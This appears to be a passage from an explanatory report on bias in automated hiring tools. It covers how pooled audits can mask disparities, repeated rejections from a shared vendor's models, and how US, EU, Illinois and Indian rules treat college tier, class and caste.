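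Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the same team, suggests imagining a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and disfavours them for finance jobs. With invented figures, and 500 applicants of each race for each job, the result might look like this:

| | Black applicants passed | White applicants passed | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
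|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70% | 60% | 0.86 |
| Finance | 30% | 40% | 0.75 |
| Both together | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

The finance job fails the rule, but the combined figures look perfect. If a vendor's model scored graduates of famous colleges higher for analyst jobs but not for warehouse jobs, an audit that combined all the vendor's clients might also miss the preference.

The true number of affected positions is uncertain because about 60% of applicants did not report their race, and the researchers had to leave out positions with too few who did. They expect that this led to an undercount.

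### One vendor, repeated rejections

The same study found that applicants who failed one screening were unusually likely to fail others. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four. The models rejected about 42% of applications on average, so if the decisions were independent, roughly 3% of these applicants (0.42⁴) would be rejected from all four. Even among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten.

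Part of the explanation is that applicants could take the games only once every 330 days, so each new model used the same results. Some employers even shared a model, although few applicants applied to two employers that shared one.

Bommasani and colleagues compared this pattern with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious résumés to 108 large American companies, where repeated rejections were no more common than chance would predict. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the fictitious résumés were designed to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and weaker ones would be rejected repeatedly even if employers used different vendors. The researchers acknowledge that they could not measure applicants' quality.

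The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, and every applicant passed at least 52. Because people do not apply for every job, they then limited each person to plausible positions. Applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of failing all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

Language models could put applicants from a particular college at a disadvantage with many employers at once. Recruiters at different firms have different tastes, so an applicant from Stony Brook who loses out at one may do well at another. If the firms all use the same model with similar prompts, the applicant may lose the same fraction of a point at all of them. Disparate impact law does not deal with this well, because it judges each employer's practice separately and protects only certain groups.

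### Which audits would cover college tier or class

Several governments have written rules for AI screening. The table shows what the main rules require and whether they would detect a preference based on college tier or family background.

| Rule | Main requirement | College tier or class? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Yearly independent audit of hiring tools by sex, race and ethnicity | No |
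| California employment rules, in force since October 2025 | No discrimination by automated hiring tools, including through proxies; records kept for four years | Only if a protected group is worse off |
| Colorado's 2024 AI law | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination in hiring, education, lending and other areas | Only if a protected group is worse off |
| EU AI Act | Risk management, data checks and human oversight for hiring and admissions systems | Possibly |

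New York City's law, enforced since 2023, is the only one of the four built around a regular published audit, but it sets no minimum ratio that a tool has to reach. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance appears to let vendors merge data from many employers, which could hide the disparities they found. They also cite research showing that employers can avoid the law by deciding for themselves that it doesn't apply to them.

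The city's method has another weakness for tools that give scores. The audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, even if the employer interviews only the top few. Suppose the average scores of two equal-sized groups differ by 0.2 standard deviations. The ratio of their shares above the median is about 0.85, which looks acceptable, but the ratio of their shares in the top 10% is about 0.70.

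California's employment rules define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one, which could cover attendance at a historically Black college or university (HBCU). Starting in January 2027, the state's privacy rules will require companies that use automated systems for hiring or admissions to provide notices and, in some cases, a way to opt out. Colorado postponed its 2024 AI law from February to June 2026, and legislators have worked on a narrower replacement, so the original text is a poor guide to employers' current duties. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected traits in AI hiring decisions, but it has no similar rule for colleges.

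The EU AI Act classes systems that screen job applicants or decide on admission to education as high-risk. Most of the resulting duties were set to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. The Act requires developers to check training data for biases that could harm fundamental rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on "social origin", property and birth, which are much closer to class than any of the grounds in Title VII. A thorough developer would therefore test for bias by family background, although the Act prescribes no ratio for this test and does not mention college tier.

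An employer that wants to know how its screening affects applicants from different college tiers or social classes will usually have to audit it voluntarily. The four-fifths calculation works as well for first-generation students or Pell Grant recipients as for race, provided that the employer collects this information separately and keeps it from the people and models making the decisions.

### Caste

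Title VII does not mention caste, so an American applicant would usually have to argue that caste discrimination is a form of discrimination by race, religion or national origin. In February 2023, Seattle became the first American city to explicitly ban caste discrimination, and Fresno, California, followed later that year. California's legislature also passed a statewide ban that year, but the governor vetoed it, saying that existing law already covered caste.

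India's constitution forbids the state from discriminating by caste and guarantees equal opportunity in public employment, but it does not generally bind private employers in their hiring. A 1989 law punishes specific offences against members of Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, such as social or economic boycotts, but it has no equivalent of disparate impact. A private company whose model shortlists only IIT graduates therefore runs little legal risk, even if few of those graduates come from disadvantaged castes. Reserved admission to the IITs makes such underrepresentation less likely.
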